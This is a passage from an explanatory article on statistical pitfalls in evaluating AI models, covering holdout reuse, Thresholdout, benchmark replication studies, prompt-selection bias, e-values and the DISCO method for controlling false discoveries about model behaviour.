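The gap will typically be about 27 percentage points. Since this is the 41st test, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/41, which here means a gap of more than 22 points. The high-risk subgroup exceeds this threshold in roughly 80% of such analyses, although its gap on fresh prompts would average zero.

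The correction fails because it counts only the 41 tests that the evaluator ran. Each of the first 40 gaps could have been positive or negative, so the evaluator could have ended up with any of 2⁴⁰ risk scores, about a trillion. The evaluator tested only one of them, but had already used the data to choose the one that fitted best. Correcting for all trillion would be valid, but a gap would then have to exceed about 52 points to count as significant. In less mechanical analyses, nobody can list all the claims that the evaluator might have tested.

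Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that the problem remains even if the evaluator tests each claim on a different random subset of the same data.

### How many prompts would be enough?

Suppose the evaluator wants every estimated rate to lie within ε of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one rate measured on *n* prompts, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error to 2exp(−2*n*ε²). For *T* questions fixed in advance, the chance that any estimate goes wrong is at most *T* times this. Requiring that product to be no more than δ gives

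*n* ≥ ln(2*T*/δ)/(2ε²).

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, explain that this formula no longer applies once feedback shapes the next question. The simplest remedy is a fresh sample of this size for every question, which takes *T* times as many prompts:

*n* ≥ *T* ln(2*T*/δ)/(2ε²).

They also work out a compromise in which the analyst reuses one sample but receives only a limited signal each time. With a yes/no signal before each question, there are two possible first questions, four possible second questions, and so on. Over 20 questions this makes about 2.1 million possible questions, and the sample has to be large enough for all of them. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of any error, the formulas give:

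| How the evaluator asks 20 questions | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| All fixed in advance, one sample | about 1,340 |
| Each may depend on earlier yes/no signals, one sample | about 3,650 |
| Each may depend on everything seen so far, fresh sample each time | about 26,700 |

The difference grows with the number of questions. A thousand questions fixed in advance would need about 2,120 prompts, while a thousand fresh samples would total 2.1 million.

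These figures are conservative. For a single rate, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 prompts, while the normal approximation requires at most 384. The figures count only the prompts on which the evaluator measures the rate, so if a subgroup contains a tenth of all prompts, the evaluator needs ten times as many prompts overall.

Hubis and colleagues built the compromise into a program that helps developers keep track of a test set. The developers can't see the test set while it is in use. They submit each new version of their model and learn only which of a few ranges contains the gap between its scores on their own data and on the hidden data. After the agreed number of submissions, the program signals that a new test set is needed and can release the old one to the developers. An evaluator can likewise add a used confirmation sample to the discovery sample for the next search.

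### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to get more than yes/no signals from one confirmation sample, which they call the holdout. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may look freely at the discovery sample, and may ask about any quantity that averages between 0 and 1, such as a failure rate. The algorithm needs a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget, such as 10. It then works as follows:

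1. The program computes the quantity on both samples.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and checks whether the two values differ by more than that.
3. If they do not, the program returns the discovery value, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, the program returns the holdout value with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

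If the failure rate on some type of prompt is 31% in the discovery sample and 30% in the holdout, the program will probably return 31%. If the rates are 36% and 29%, it will probably return something close to 29%, and the budget will fall from 10 to 9.

Because of the noise, replacing any one holdout case would barely change the probability of each possible answer. Researchers first developed this property, called differential privacy, to protect people's records in databases. Here it prevents the analyst from learning enough about particular holdout cases to fit a claim to their quirks.

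Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on simulated data in which the features were unrelated to the labels. Each of the two samples had 10,000 cases with 10,000 random features, and a coin flip gave each case one of two labels. The analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both samples, kept the 500 strongest, and combined them into a rule for predicting the label. No rule could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. With an ordinary holdout, the rule seemed to be right more than 63% of the time on both samples. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 of the features were weakly related to the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good rule.

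The proof behind the method is less encouraging for an evaluator. Suppose the analyst asks *m* questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, except with probability β. For a budget of *B*, the simpler of the paper's two bounds works out to

*n* ≥ 1536 × *B* × ln(4*m*/β)/τ².

With 20 questions, τ and β both 0.05 and a budget of one, this comes to about 4.5 million holdout cases, compared with 26,700 in total if the analyst draws a fresh sample for each question. The guarantee needs fewer cases than fresh samples only when the analyst asks more than about 3,000 questions for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the values in the proof for direct use, and their simulation used less noise than the proof requires. The simulation is evidence that the idea can work with 10,000 cases, but an evaluator who copied its settings would have no guarantee.

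Small samples can also use up the budget after a few questions, even if the evaluator has not searched for anything. If a subgroup has 100 prompts in each sample and a true failure rate of 40%, the two observed rates will differ by more than 4 points over half the time by chance alone.

### Revealing only pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok's own proposal, the Generic Holdout, reveals less. The analyst explores the discovery sample freely, proposes a claim with a test, and learns only whether the claim passed on the holdout. The analyst must not see the p-value or the size of the effect. If the claim fails, the analyst can go back to the discovery sample and propose another, up to a total of *s* claims, but has to stop once *k* claims have passed. If each test has a false positive rate of *p*, the chance of accepting any false claim is at most

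*s^k* × *p*.

When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary Bonferroni correction. The analyst continues only after a claim fails, so the whole list of claims could have been written in advance by assuming that every claim would fail. The holdout therefore doesn't affect which claims are on the list, and the analyst only has to correct for the list's length. With 20 claims and an overall error rate of 5%, each test must use a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. An analyst who wants to continue until two claims have passed needs a level of 0.05/400 = 0.000125, because the timing of the first pass reveals some information about the holdout.

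This protects the evaluator in the example of the 40 descriptors. If all 40 tests return "fail", the evaluator doesn't know the direction of each gap and can't use the gaps to build the high-risk subgroup. The evaluator could still build a risk score from the discovery sample, but chance errors in that sample would not carry over to the holdout.

Thresholdout's budget falls when a pattern from the discovery sample disagrees with the holdout, so an evaluator whose searches mostly turn up noise will exhaust it quickly. The Generic Holdout can test a long series of false claims but has to stop after a few successes, which suits an evaluator looking for one or two real weaknesses. But a report also needs the size of the effect, which a pass does not provide, so Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout for the final numbers.

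Reusing held-out prompts safely also depends on nobody seeing how close a failed claim came to passing. An evaluator with the confirmation answers on their own computer can easily check this. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could hold the data and return only a pass or a fail, and an evaluation team could give the same job to a colleague.

### Evidence from image benchmarks and competitions

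If reusing test data makes scores unreliable, the effect should appear in the most popular benchmarks. Researchers tuned image classifiers against the same public test images for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for this by building new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They ran a wide range of old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

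Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which comes from tuning models to the old test images
- the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder
- random error from the choice of new images.

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, random error is at most about 1 point either way, so it can't explain the drop. To tell the other two apart, they compared models. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most. The opposite happened. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Across all models, the relationship was close to a straight line:

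new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7% (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2% (ImageNet).

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old images therefore corresponded to more than a point on the new ones, and the models ranked in almost the same order on both sets. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing the easiest of their candidate images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning to the old images is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

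The argument is strong but indirect. If better models also cope better with harder images, that advantage could hide some damage from tuning, but the damage would have to be small for the models' ranking to change so little.

A second study avoided the problem of harder images. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to build predictive models. Throughout each competition, participants could check their progress against one held-out set, which determined a public ranking. A separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and reported little evidence of substantial overfitting, across many kinds of data and model.

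### Why small subgroups are more exposed

Both studies concern a model's average score over a whole test set. They provide much less reassurance about subgroups, mainly because subgroups contain fewer examples. Suppose a thousand equally good models each get about 75% of 10,000 images right, and their chance errors are independent. The standard error of each score is 0.43 points, and the highest score will overstate that model's accuracy by about 1.4 points. On a subgroup of 100 images, the highest score would be about 14 points too high. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces both overstatements, but the subgroup scores are still ten times as noisy.

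The differences between models were also large compared with the noise. ImageNet accuracies in Recht and colleagues' study ranged from about 21% to 83%, so an error of a point or two could rarely change the order. When an evaluator looks for contexts in which one model behaves differently, the true differences may be 5 points or zero.

The kind of feedback also matters. A leaderboard competitor sees one overall score, while an evaluator searching for subgroups can see which prompts the model failed and build the next claim around them. The evaluator is more like Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst, who checked 10,000 features separately against the holdout, than like a Kaggle competitor.

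An earlier paper on the CIFAR-10 replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), was cautious about extending its findings even to other overall scores. It called for similar experiments on other tasks, such as language modelling.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

Language model evaluations involve a kind of reuse that image benchmarks mostly didn't. Developers often try many wordings of an instruction and report the highest score, so the winner's curse applies to the choice of wording. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the size of this effect in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* and proposed a correction called SIREN.

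SIREN starts after the search for wordings has produced a fixed shortlist. It needs a pool of questions that the search did not use, which it splits in half at random, 10 times in the paper's experiments. In each split, one half of the questions determines the weight of each wording, with more weight for higher scores, and the other half supplies the scores for the weighted average. SIREN reports the average over the 10 splits. Its confidence interval accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the scores.

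Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They used two methods to search for wordings, random search and a program called DSPy, each with four different budgets. The table shows how far three ways of reporting were from a common reference value, averaged over 44 combinations of model and budget in each row:

| Subject and search method | Winner's score on the full pool | Winner chosen on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
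|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The choice of reporting method could change the decision about whether tuning had improved on the default wording. The winner's score agreed with the reference in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN agreed in 167.

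The comparison favours SIREN, however, because the reference is the long-run result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With the settings used, that rule gives the wordings nearly equal weights, so two wordings that score 40% and 30% get weights of about 52% and 48%. The reference is therefore close to the average score of all the shortlisted wordings, but a developer would normally deploy the best one. If that wording really is better than the others, its score will look overstated against the reference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences for the other methods partly reflect different reporting rules.

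The second column helps separate the two effects. It shows the average score over repeated splits, where half the questions are used to choose a winner and the rest to score it. When the full pool is used for both, the winner's score is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. Reusing the questions probably accounts for at most that difference, and perhaps less, because choosing the best wording is less reliable with half the questions than with all of them.

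This overstatement is small, less than a point, but it comes from choosing among a shortlist by overall accuracy. The winner's curse will be larger if an evaluator instead tries ten wordings of a safety instruction and reports the one with the largest effect on long prompts, because each estimate rests on fewer prompts. SIREN also does not make its question pool reusable. A developer who reads the result, changes the shortlist and runs SIREN again on the same questions has begun an adaptive analysis.

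### When the provider can see the prompts

Held-out prompts can lose their value when the model's developer sees them, as well as when the evaluator learns from them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe how public benchmark questions can end up in the text used to train later models. One sign of this was that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

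Keeping the questions private only partly solves this. Most commercial models run on the provider's computers, so an evaluator has to send the provider the full text of every prompt. The provider may log the prompts and may later train on them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where candidates remember little of the exam and rarely share it widely. They argue the risk is serious, but they do not measure how often providers train on logged test prompts.

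If a provider logs the held-out prompts, running them again on the next version of the model can mislead an evaluator. Suppose the first version often failed on prompts with dates, and the provider trained the second on logs that included those prompts. The second version may then pass them while still failing on new prompts with dates. Splitting the prompts would not reveal this, since the provider received both halves. Logging cannot affect claims about the first version, because its training was already finished when it answered the prompts.

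Some evaluators try to keep their test material from developers. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and runs private leaderboards called SEAL, doesn't publish its questions and may exclude models whose developers could already have seen the questions. NIST tests face recognition software on images that it withholds from the vendors. Evaluators can get similar protection by running open-weight models on their own computers.

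When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors or verify the results. Truong and colleagues also see a conflict of interest when one company both sells training data and ranks the models trained on it. They recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For a subgroup claim, this would mean publishing the exact definition of each descriptor and withholding the confirmation prompts.

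Private questions do not prevent selective reporting either. Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models, constantly receives new prompts. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. The best of 27 scores is subject to the winner's curse even if every prompt is new.

Truong and colleagues advise evaluators to replace hidden questions regularly or generate new ones. With new prompts, neither the evaluator nor the provider could rely on knowledge of the old ones, but the new prompts have to come from the same population. Recht and colleagues closely followed a documented procedure, yet their new images were hard enough to lower ImageNet accuracy by 11 points or more.

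## Do fresh answers from the same model restore the guarantee?

Methods for reusing held-out prompts assume that new data is scarce. In medicine it is, because recruiting patients takes years and a patient's first treatment can't be repeated. A language model can answer a new prompt within seconds, so an evaluator can test each new claim on prompts that played no part in forming it. This solves the main problem with reusing prompts, though searching for subgroups still has other problems.

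### What new prompts repair, and what they don't

The evaluator who built a "high-risk" subgroup from 40 meaningless descriptors seemed to confirm it about 80% of the time on the same 200 prompts. On 200 new prompts, this would happen only 5% of the time. New answers to the old prompts would not help, because they would still reflect those prompts' quirks.

Fresh data do not reduce the number of claims tested, so an evaluator who tests many claims still has to correct for that number.

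Even with a single claim, the evaluator can also go wrong by using the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the first 100 prompts give p = 0.12, so the evaluator adds another 100, tests all 200 together, and keeps adding prompts and retesting until the result is significant. Every prompt is new, but each test gives the evaluator another chance to stop on a lucky result. If the claim is false, the chance of a significant result is about 14% with five tests and 25% with twenty.

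Another problem is that a single language model often writes all the new prompts, so they may share its tendencies. The model under test may also change during the study, because the provider may update it or it may retain information from earlier conversations. The system may also return a stored answer instead of generating a new one.

### Evidence that can accumulate

E-values solve the stopping problem. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. It is like the amount an evaluator ends up with after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If there is no effect, that amount averages at most $1, so it will be $20 or more in at most one case in twenty. An e-value of at least 20 is therefore significant at the 5% level.

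An evaluator who has a p-value can convert it with a function called a calibrator. One common choice is

*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes in advance. If there is no effect, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of κ*p*^(κ−1) over that range is exactly 1.

| p-value | e-value with κ = 0.5 | e-value with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
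| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 50.2 |

A smaller κ is a more aggressive bet, which pays more for strong evidence and loses more when the evidence is weak.

Converting a p-value to an e-value weakens the evidence. With κ = 0.5, a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) illustrates the loss with another calibrator, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9. Converting back by taking 1/*e* gives a p-value of 0.11.

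In return, the evaluator can multiply e-values from successive rounds of new data:

*E_t* = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e_t*.

Two rounds with p-values of 0.01 give a product of 5 × 5 = 25, which passes the limit of 20. If there is no effect, each new factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before, so the product also averages at most 1. The evaluator may check the product after every round and stop whenever they like, because no stopping rule can raise that average above 1. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many rounds they run.

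*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) recommends e-values when one experiment may lead to another. A first e-value of 3 is weak evidence, but the evaluator can multiply it by the e-value from the next experiment. A p-value of 0.1 is hard to combine with later results once it has influenced the decision to collect them. For a single test of fixed size, the ordinary p-value is usually more powerful.

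### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas also adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their rule, e-BH, sorts the e-values of *K* hypotheses from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank *k* at which

*k* × *E*₍*k*₎/*K* ≥ 1/α,

where *E*₍*k*₎ is the e-value at that rank and α is the limit on the false discovery rate. It then reports the top *k* hypotheses. Equivalently, the e-value at rank *k* must be at least *K*/(α*k*).

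Suppose an evaluator tests ten hypotheses with a limit of 0.1. The three largest e-values are 120, 60 and 25, and the rest are below 5:

| Rank | e-value | Needed if *K* = 10 | Needed if *K* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 25 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 to 10 | below 5 | 25 to 10 | 100 to 40 |

The evaluator reports two hypotheses. If they had allowed for 40 hypotheses in advance and tested only these ten, they would have to use the last column and would report none.

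The proof is short. If e-BH reports *R* hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least *K*/(α*R*), so 1/*R* is at most α*E*/*K* for each of them. The false share of the report is the sum of 1/*R* over the false hypotheses in it, and therefore

false share ≤ (α/*K*) × (sum of the e-values of all false hypotheses).

Each of those e-values averages at most 1 and there are at most *K* of them, so the expected false share is at most α. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related, so the proof holds however much the hypotheses overlap. Hypotheses from a language model often do overlap, because many are variations on one idea. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), overlap can inflate the false discovery rate of ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg by a factor of up to roughly log *K*.

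### Why the number of hypotheses has to be fixed

The proof treats *K* as a constant. An investigator who invents hypotheses along the way doesn't know in advance how many there will be, and using the final count as *K* can break the guarantee.

Suppose every hypothesis is false. The investigator tests them one at a time, using an e-value for hypothesis number *j* that is 10*j* with probability 1/(10*j*) and zero otherwise. Each e-value averages 1, so all of them are valid. The investigator stops at the first nonzero e-value. If that happens at hypothesis *j*, the number of hypotheses tested is *K* = *j*. With a limit of 0.1, e-BH then requires an e-value of 10*j*, so the investigator reports that hypothesis. Over as many as 30 hypotheses, this happens about 33% of the time, more than three times the intended error rate. *K* is unreliable because the investigator kept it small by stopping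 when a false hypothesis had a large e-value by chance.

The safe alternative is to set *K* to the largest number of hypotheses that the budget allows. A budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allows 30 hypotheses. An investigator who spends several batches on each promising idea may test only ten hypotheses, and then every e-value has to be three times as large as it would with *K* = 10.

### DISCO's loop

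Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, propose a way to use the observed number. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes). A language model runs the investigation in rounds:

1. The model, acting as selector, either returns to an earlier hypothesis or writes a new one.
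2. If the hypothesis is new, a fresh copy of the model chooses the statistical test, the baseline rate and the direction. Later rounds on the same hypothesis must use the same choices.
3. Another copy, which has seen no results, writes a batch of 20 to 50 new prompts.
4. The target model answers them, a program or a model scores the answers, and the test gives a p-value.
5. The program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running product for that hypothesis.

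When the query budget runs out, the program applies e-BH with *K* equal to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

Two restrictions make this possible. Under the freezing rule, the selector can't return to a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a set maximum or it has had a set number of rounds. The experiments on language and image models used a maximum of 50 and a limit of three rounds. Under the binning rule, the selector receives only the range that each e-value falls into, and never the target's answers. The main version used three ranges, which were below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or above. The program abandoned any hypothesis in the lowest range.

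Suppose a false hypothesis has reached an e-value of 45 by luck. A selector that received the exact figure could stop proposing new hypotheses, which would keep *K* small and help this one pass. With binning, it receives the same label for 45 as for 2, so the final number of hypotheses can't depend on which of the two it was. Given the history of its ranges, the e-value *E* of a false hypothesis is therefore independent of *K*, and

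E[*E*/*K* | ranges] = E[*E* | ranges] × E[1/*K* | ranges].

This is the step that failed for the investigator who stopped after a lucky win.

### What the bounds promise

The selector does learn when a false hypothesis reaches the maximum, so DISCO has to allow for that separately. The bound that holds before a run begins is

FDR ≤ α*E_A* + *K̄P_H*.

*E_A* is the average e-value of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the maximum, at the number of rounds that makes this average largest. *P_H* is the chance that a false hypothesis reaches the maximum within the allowed rounds, and *K̄* is the largest possible number of hypotheses. Analysts can simulate *E_A* and *P_H* in advance because the behaviour of p-values under a true null hypothesis is known.

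With two ranges, κ = 0.2, a maximum of 50, three rounds and at most 30 hypotheses, *E_A* is 0.75 and *P_H* is 0.0026. *E_A* is below 1 because it leaves out the luckiest outcomes. If α is 0.05, the bound is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 12%. Madras and colleagues reduce this to 6.8% by noting that a budget of 30 batches can't give all 30 hypotheses three rounds. With κ = 0.5 and a maximum of 200, the bound is about 5%.

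A second bound uses the results of the finished run. Let *K*_obs be the number of hypotheses tested, and *E_A*(*n*) the average e-value of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the maximum for *n* rounds. The program computes

ε = (1/*K*_obs) × (sum of *E_A*(*n*) over the hypotheses that stayed below the maximum)

δ = *K*_obs × *P_H*.

If no false hypothesis reached the maximum, the expected false share is at most αε. The chance that a false hypothesis did reach it is at most δ on average.

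For example, suppose a run with the same settings tests 12 hypotheses, four reach 50, and the other eight get one round each. Then ε = 8 × 0.75/12 = 0.5. The evaluator can run e-BH with a limit of 0.2, which halves the e-values needed, and still expect at most 10% of the findings to be false. This guarantee does not cover the roughly 3% of runs (12 × 0.0026) in which a false hypothesis might reach the maximum.

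Madras and colleagues use this second bound in their experiments, where δ averages about 0.03. They describe the 10% guarantee as holding with about 97% probability. Adding δ to the 10% gives a limit of about 13% that covers every run. To keep the overall limit at 10%, the evaluator can subtract δ from α before dividing by ε.

### If the model remembers or changes

DISCO also requires what Madras and colleagues call memoryless sampling. Given the current prompt, the model's answer must not depend on any earlier prompt, answer or hypothesis. The investigator may still choose prompts based on earlier results.

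The condition comes from *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025), which shows that e-BH can fail when an evaluator uses the results for one hypothesis to decide when to stop testing another. This can happen if the data for the first hypothesis reveal future data for the second.

When a system stores answers, an evaluator can end up betting on an outcome they already know. Suppose they test one hypothesis on 30 prompts and notice that the answers also favour a different hypothesis. If they send the same 30 prompts to test that one, the system returns the saved answers instead of generating new ones.

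If a model has memory between conversations, the investigation may partly create the pattern it reports. For example, after dozens of prompts about recipes in French, the model may change how it writes recipes.

The e-values remain valid after an unannounced update if neither the old nor the new version of the model has the pattern being tested. But if the old version had the pattern and the new one doesn't, the evidence collected before the update may be enough for the report to include the hypothesis, and the report will then describe a model that nobody uses any more.

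Madras and colleagues note that any fixed model satisfies the assumption. An evaluator can guarantee that the model stays fixed by running an open-weight model on their own computers. With a hosted model, they can start a new conversation for each prompt, avoid sending the same prompt twice and request a dated version, but they still rely on the provider to keep the system unchanged.

The p-values must be valid too, which usually requires the prompts in a batch to be independent. DISCO's prompt writer produces the whole batch at once. It is told to vary the prompts and given a list of earlier ones to avoid, but it may still write ten versions of one idea, which form a cluster like prompts from a single template. Multiplying e-values across rounds compounds the resulting errors. If invalid p-values raise the average e-value of a false hypothesis from 1 to 1.2 in each round, the average product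 after three rounds is about 1.7.

### What investigators find without tests

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with other methods on two text tasks and three image tasks:

| Task | What the investigator looked for | Queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Word Count | Dishes for which the model writes shorter recipes in English than in French | 900 |
| Hedging | Contested topics on which the model answers without words of doubt | 600 |
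| Cats | Prompts that produce cats of a certain colour, such as orange | 400 |
| Handedness | Activities for which the model draws mostly right-handed people | 400 |
| Symmetry | Patterns that the model can or can't complete as a mirror image | 400 |

The investigators were Gemini, GPT and Claude models, and the targets were Gemini and GPT models.

Five of the methods used no statistical tests. In the simplest, self-report, the investigator asked the target to describe its own behaviour. Two others spread prompts over fixed categories. In adaptive red teaming, the investigator wrote unusual or difficult prompts in response to earlier answers. The most elaborate, the investigator agent, kept a log of everything it had seen and used that log to choose its prompts and its conclusions.

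Averaged over all tasks, these methods had false discovery rates between about 0.4 and nearly 1. In one run, the target's self-report led to the claim that an image model often failed to complete patterns that were dense, fragmented or on a coloured background. The model completed 99 of 100 new test patterns correctly.

The averages combine very different results. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming against the same target had a false discovery rate of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the investigator and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good investigator may rarely need correction, but without tests, an evaluator can't tell whether their investigator is good.

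### The price of e-BH and the gain from DISCO

Madras and colleagues then added e-BH to the five methods. Each investigator used half of its queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them. The false discovery rate fell to 5% or less on average in the text tasks and to between 7% and 19% in the image tasks. The methods also lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries. Some of that loss comes from searching with half as many queries, and the rest from the stricter standard of evidence.

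The e-BH procedure guarantees the 10% limit on false findings when its inputs are valid. In the handedness task, 29% of the findings from self-report were false even with e-BH (interval 19% to 42%). Madras and colleagues suspect that the limit was exceeded because some hypotheses were too poorly specified to test properly.

The next table compares methods that test hypotheses in rounds with the investigator agent. "True" means that the finding passed a later replication.

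| Method | Text: reported | Text: true | Text: FDR | Image: reported | Image: true | Image: FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no tests | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Rounds, *K* fixed in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.00 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| Every e-value of 10 or more | 8.4 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

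DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the same kind of search with *K* fixed in advance. DISCO used a "boosted" form of e-BH, which multiplies the e-values by an extra factor when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known. The guarantee Madras and colleagues prove for the fixed-*K* method covers only plain e-BH, so boosting may account for part of the gain.

The gain also varied. On the symmetry task, DISCO made 1.05 true discoveries per run and the fixed-*K* method made 1.00. The DISCO figures combine the three-range version with a version that gave the selector exact e-values and summaries of the target's failures, which weakened the bound. In the text tasks, the three-range version made 8.9 true discoveries and the version with more information made 5.3, so withholding the answers from the selector did not prevent it from finding patterns.

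The last row of the table shows that reporting every hypothesis with an e-value of at least 10 worked about as well as DISCO, although this rule doesn't control the false discovery rate. Each false hypothesis can pass with a probability of up to 10%, so if an investigator tests 27 false hypotheses and 3 true ones, nearly half of the findings could be false. In simulations where real patterns were rare, the rule exceeded the false discovery limit while DISCO stayed within it. In the real tasks, the investigators apparently proposed enough true patterns for the rule to do well, but an evaluator can't count on that with an unfamiliar model.

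### How many findings are about context?

Many of the hypotheses compare a rate with a fixed baseline rather than with the rate in other contexts. In the hedging task, the investigator tested whether the model answered without words of doubt more than 33% of the time on a given contested topic. If the model does this on 50% of contested questions regardless of topic, hypotheses about nutrition, history and economics can all pass, and be true of the model, without being subgroup claims.

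Other hypotheses did make the comparison. For example, DISCO found that an image model drew more orange cats when the prompt described a gentle cat than when it described an aggressive one. An evaluator who wants to know when behaviour changes should require hypotheses to make this kind of comparison from the start.

The number of discoveries can also exceed the number of distinct patterns. The selector had instructions to avoid trivial variations but also to build on earlier successes. Restating a true pattern makes it easier for a false one to pass. With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 0.1, a lone finding needs an e-value of 200. If nine versions of a true pattern have already passed, a tenth finding needs only 20.

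An empty list also doesn't show that the model has no such patterns. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a framework that directly tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes against the hypothesis that the auditor will find one. If the evidence rejects neither, the audit is inconclusive. A pass still depends on how well the auditor searches.

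### How Madras and colleagues judged the truth

Nobody has a complete list of a model's real behaviours, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each finding. They gave a fresh copy of the investigator only the hypothesis and told it to try to disprove the hypothesis as well as prove it. The copy wrote 100 new prompts and ran a test. They counted a finding as true if the p-value was at most 0.05.

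This rule can reject real but modest patterns. If the baseline is 33% and the true rate is 43%, a test with 100 prompts gives a significant result only about 60% of the time. Madras and colleagues therefore used the Storey estimator instead for their main false discovery rates. If a hypothesis is false, its p-value is above 0.5 about half the time, so doubling the number of such p-values estimates how many findings are false. If 3 of 10 findings have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 6 false findings, or 60%.

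The Storey estimator can also overestimate the false discovery rate. When a finding's true rate is well below the baseline, its p-value is almost always above 0.5, and the estimator counts it twice. For self-report on the hedging task, the estimator gave a false discovery rate of 1.00, while counting failed replications gave 0.81. The two methods mostly agreed on average, and both put DISCO's false discovery rate at 3% or less in the text and image tasks.

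Replication with the same investigator and the same target can't reveal errors that both stages share. If the investigator always writes polite, textbook-style prompts, a pattern that exists only for such prompts will still replicate. A judge's misreadings also carry over, except in the text tasks, where programs counted the words and hedges. Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not generalise beyond the setup that generated its prompts, and leave that question to future work. An evaluator could begin to answer it by repeating the test with prompts from another model or from real users.

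### Later versions of the model

Even with unlimited queries and varied prompts, the evaluator learns about only one model. Each trained model is a single result of its training process, so the pattern might disappear if the company repeated the training with a different random seed. It might also disappear in the next release.

Evaluators can at least check whether a new version behaves differently. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test that compares scores for a changed model's answers with scores for a baseline model's answers. Each step is a bet that the two sets of scores come from different distributions, and the test multiplies the results into a running product. The evaluator can watch this product as answers arrive and declare a change once it reaches 1/α.

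Such a test can show that an earlier finding needs rechecking, but not that it still holds, because a pattern in a small subgroup can disappear while the overall distribution of scores stays almost the same. To claim that the next version also draws more orange cats for gentle prompts, an evaluator has to collect new cat drawings from that version.

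## Can a claim be registered in advance when the model is always available?

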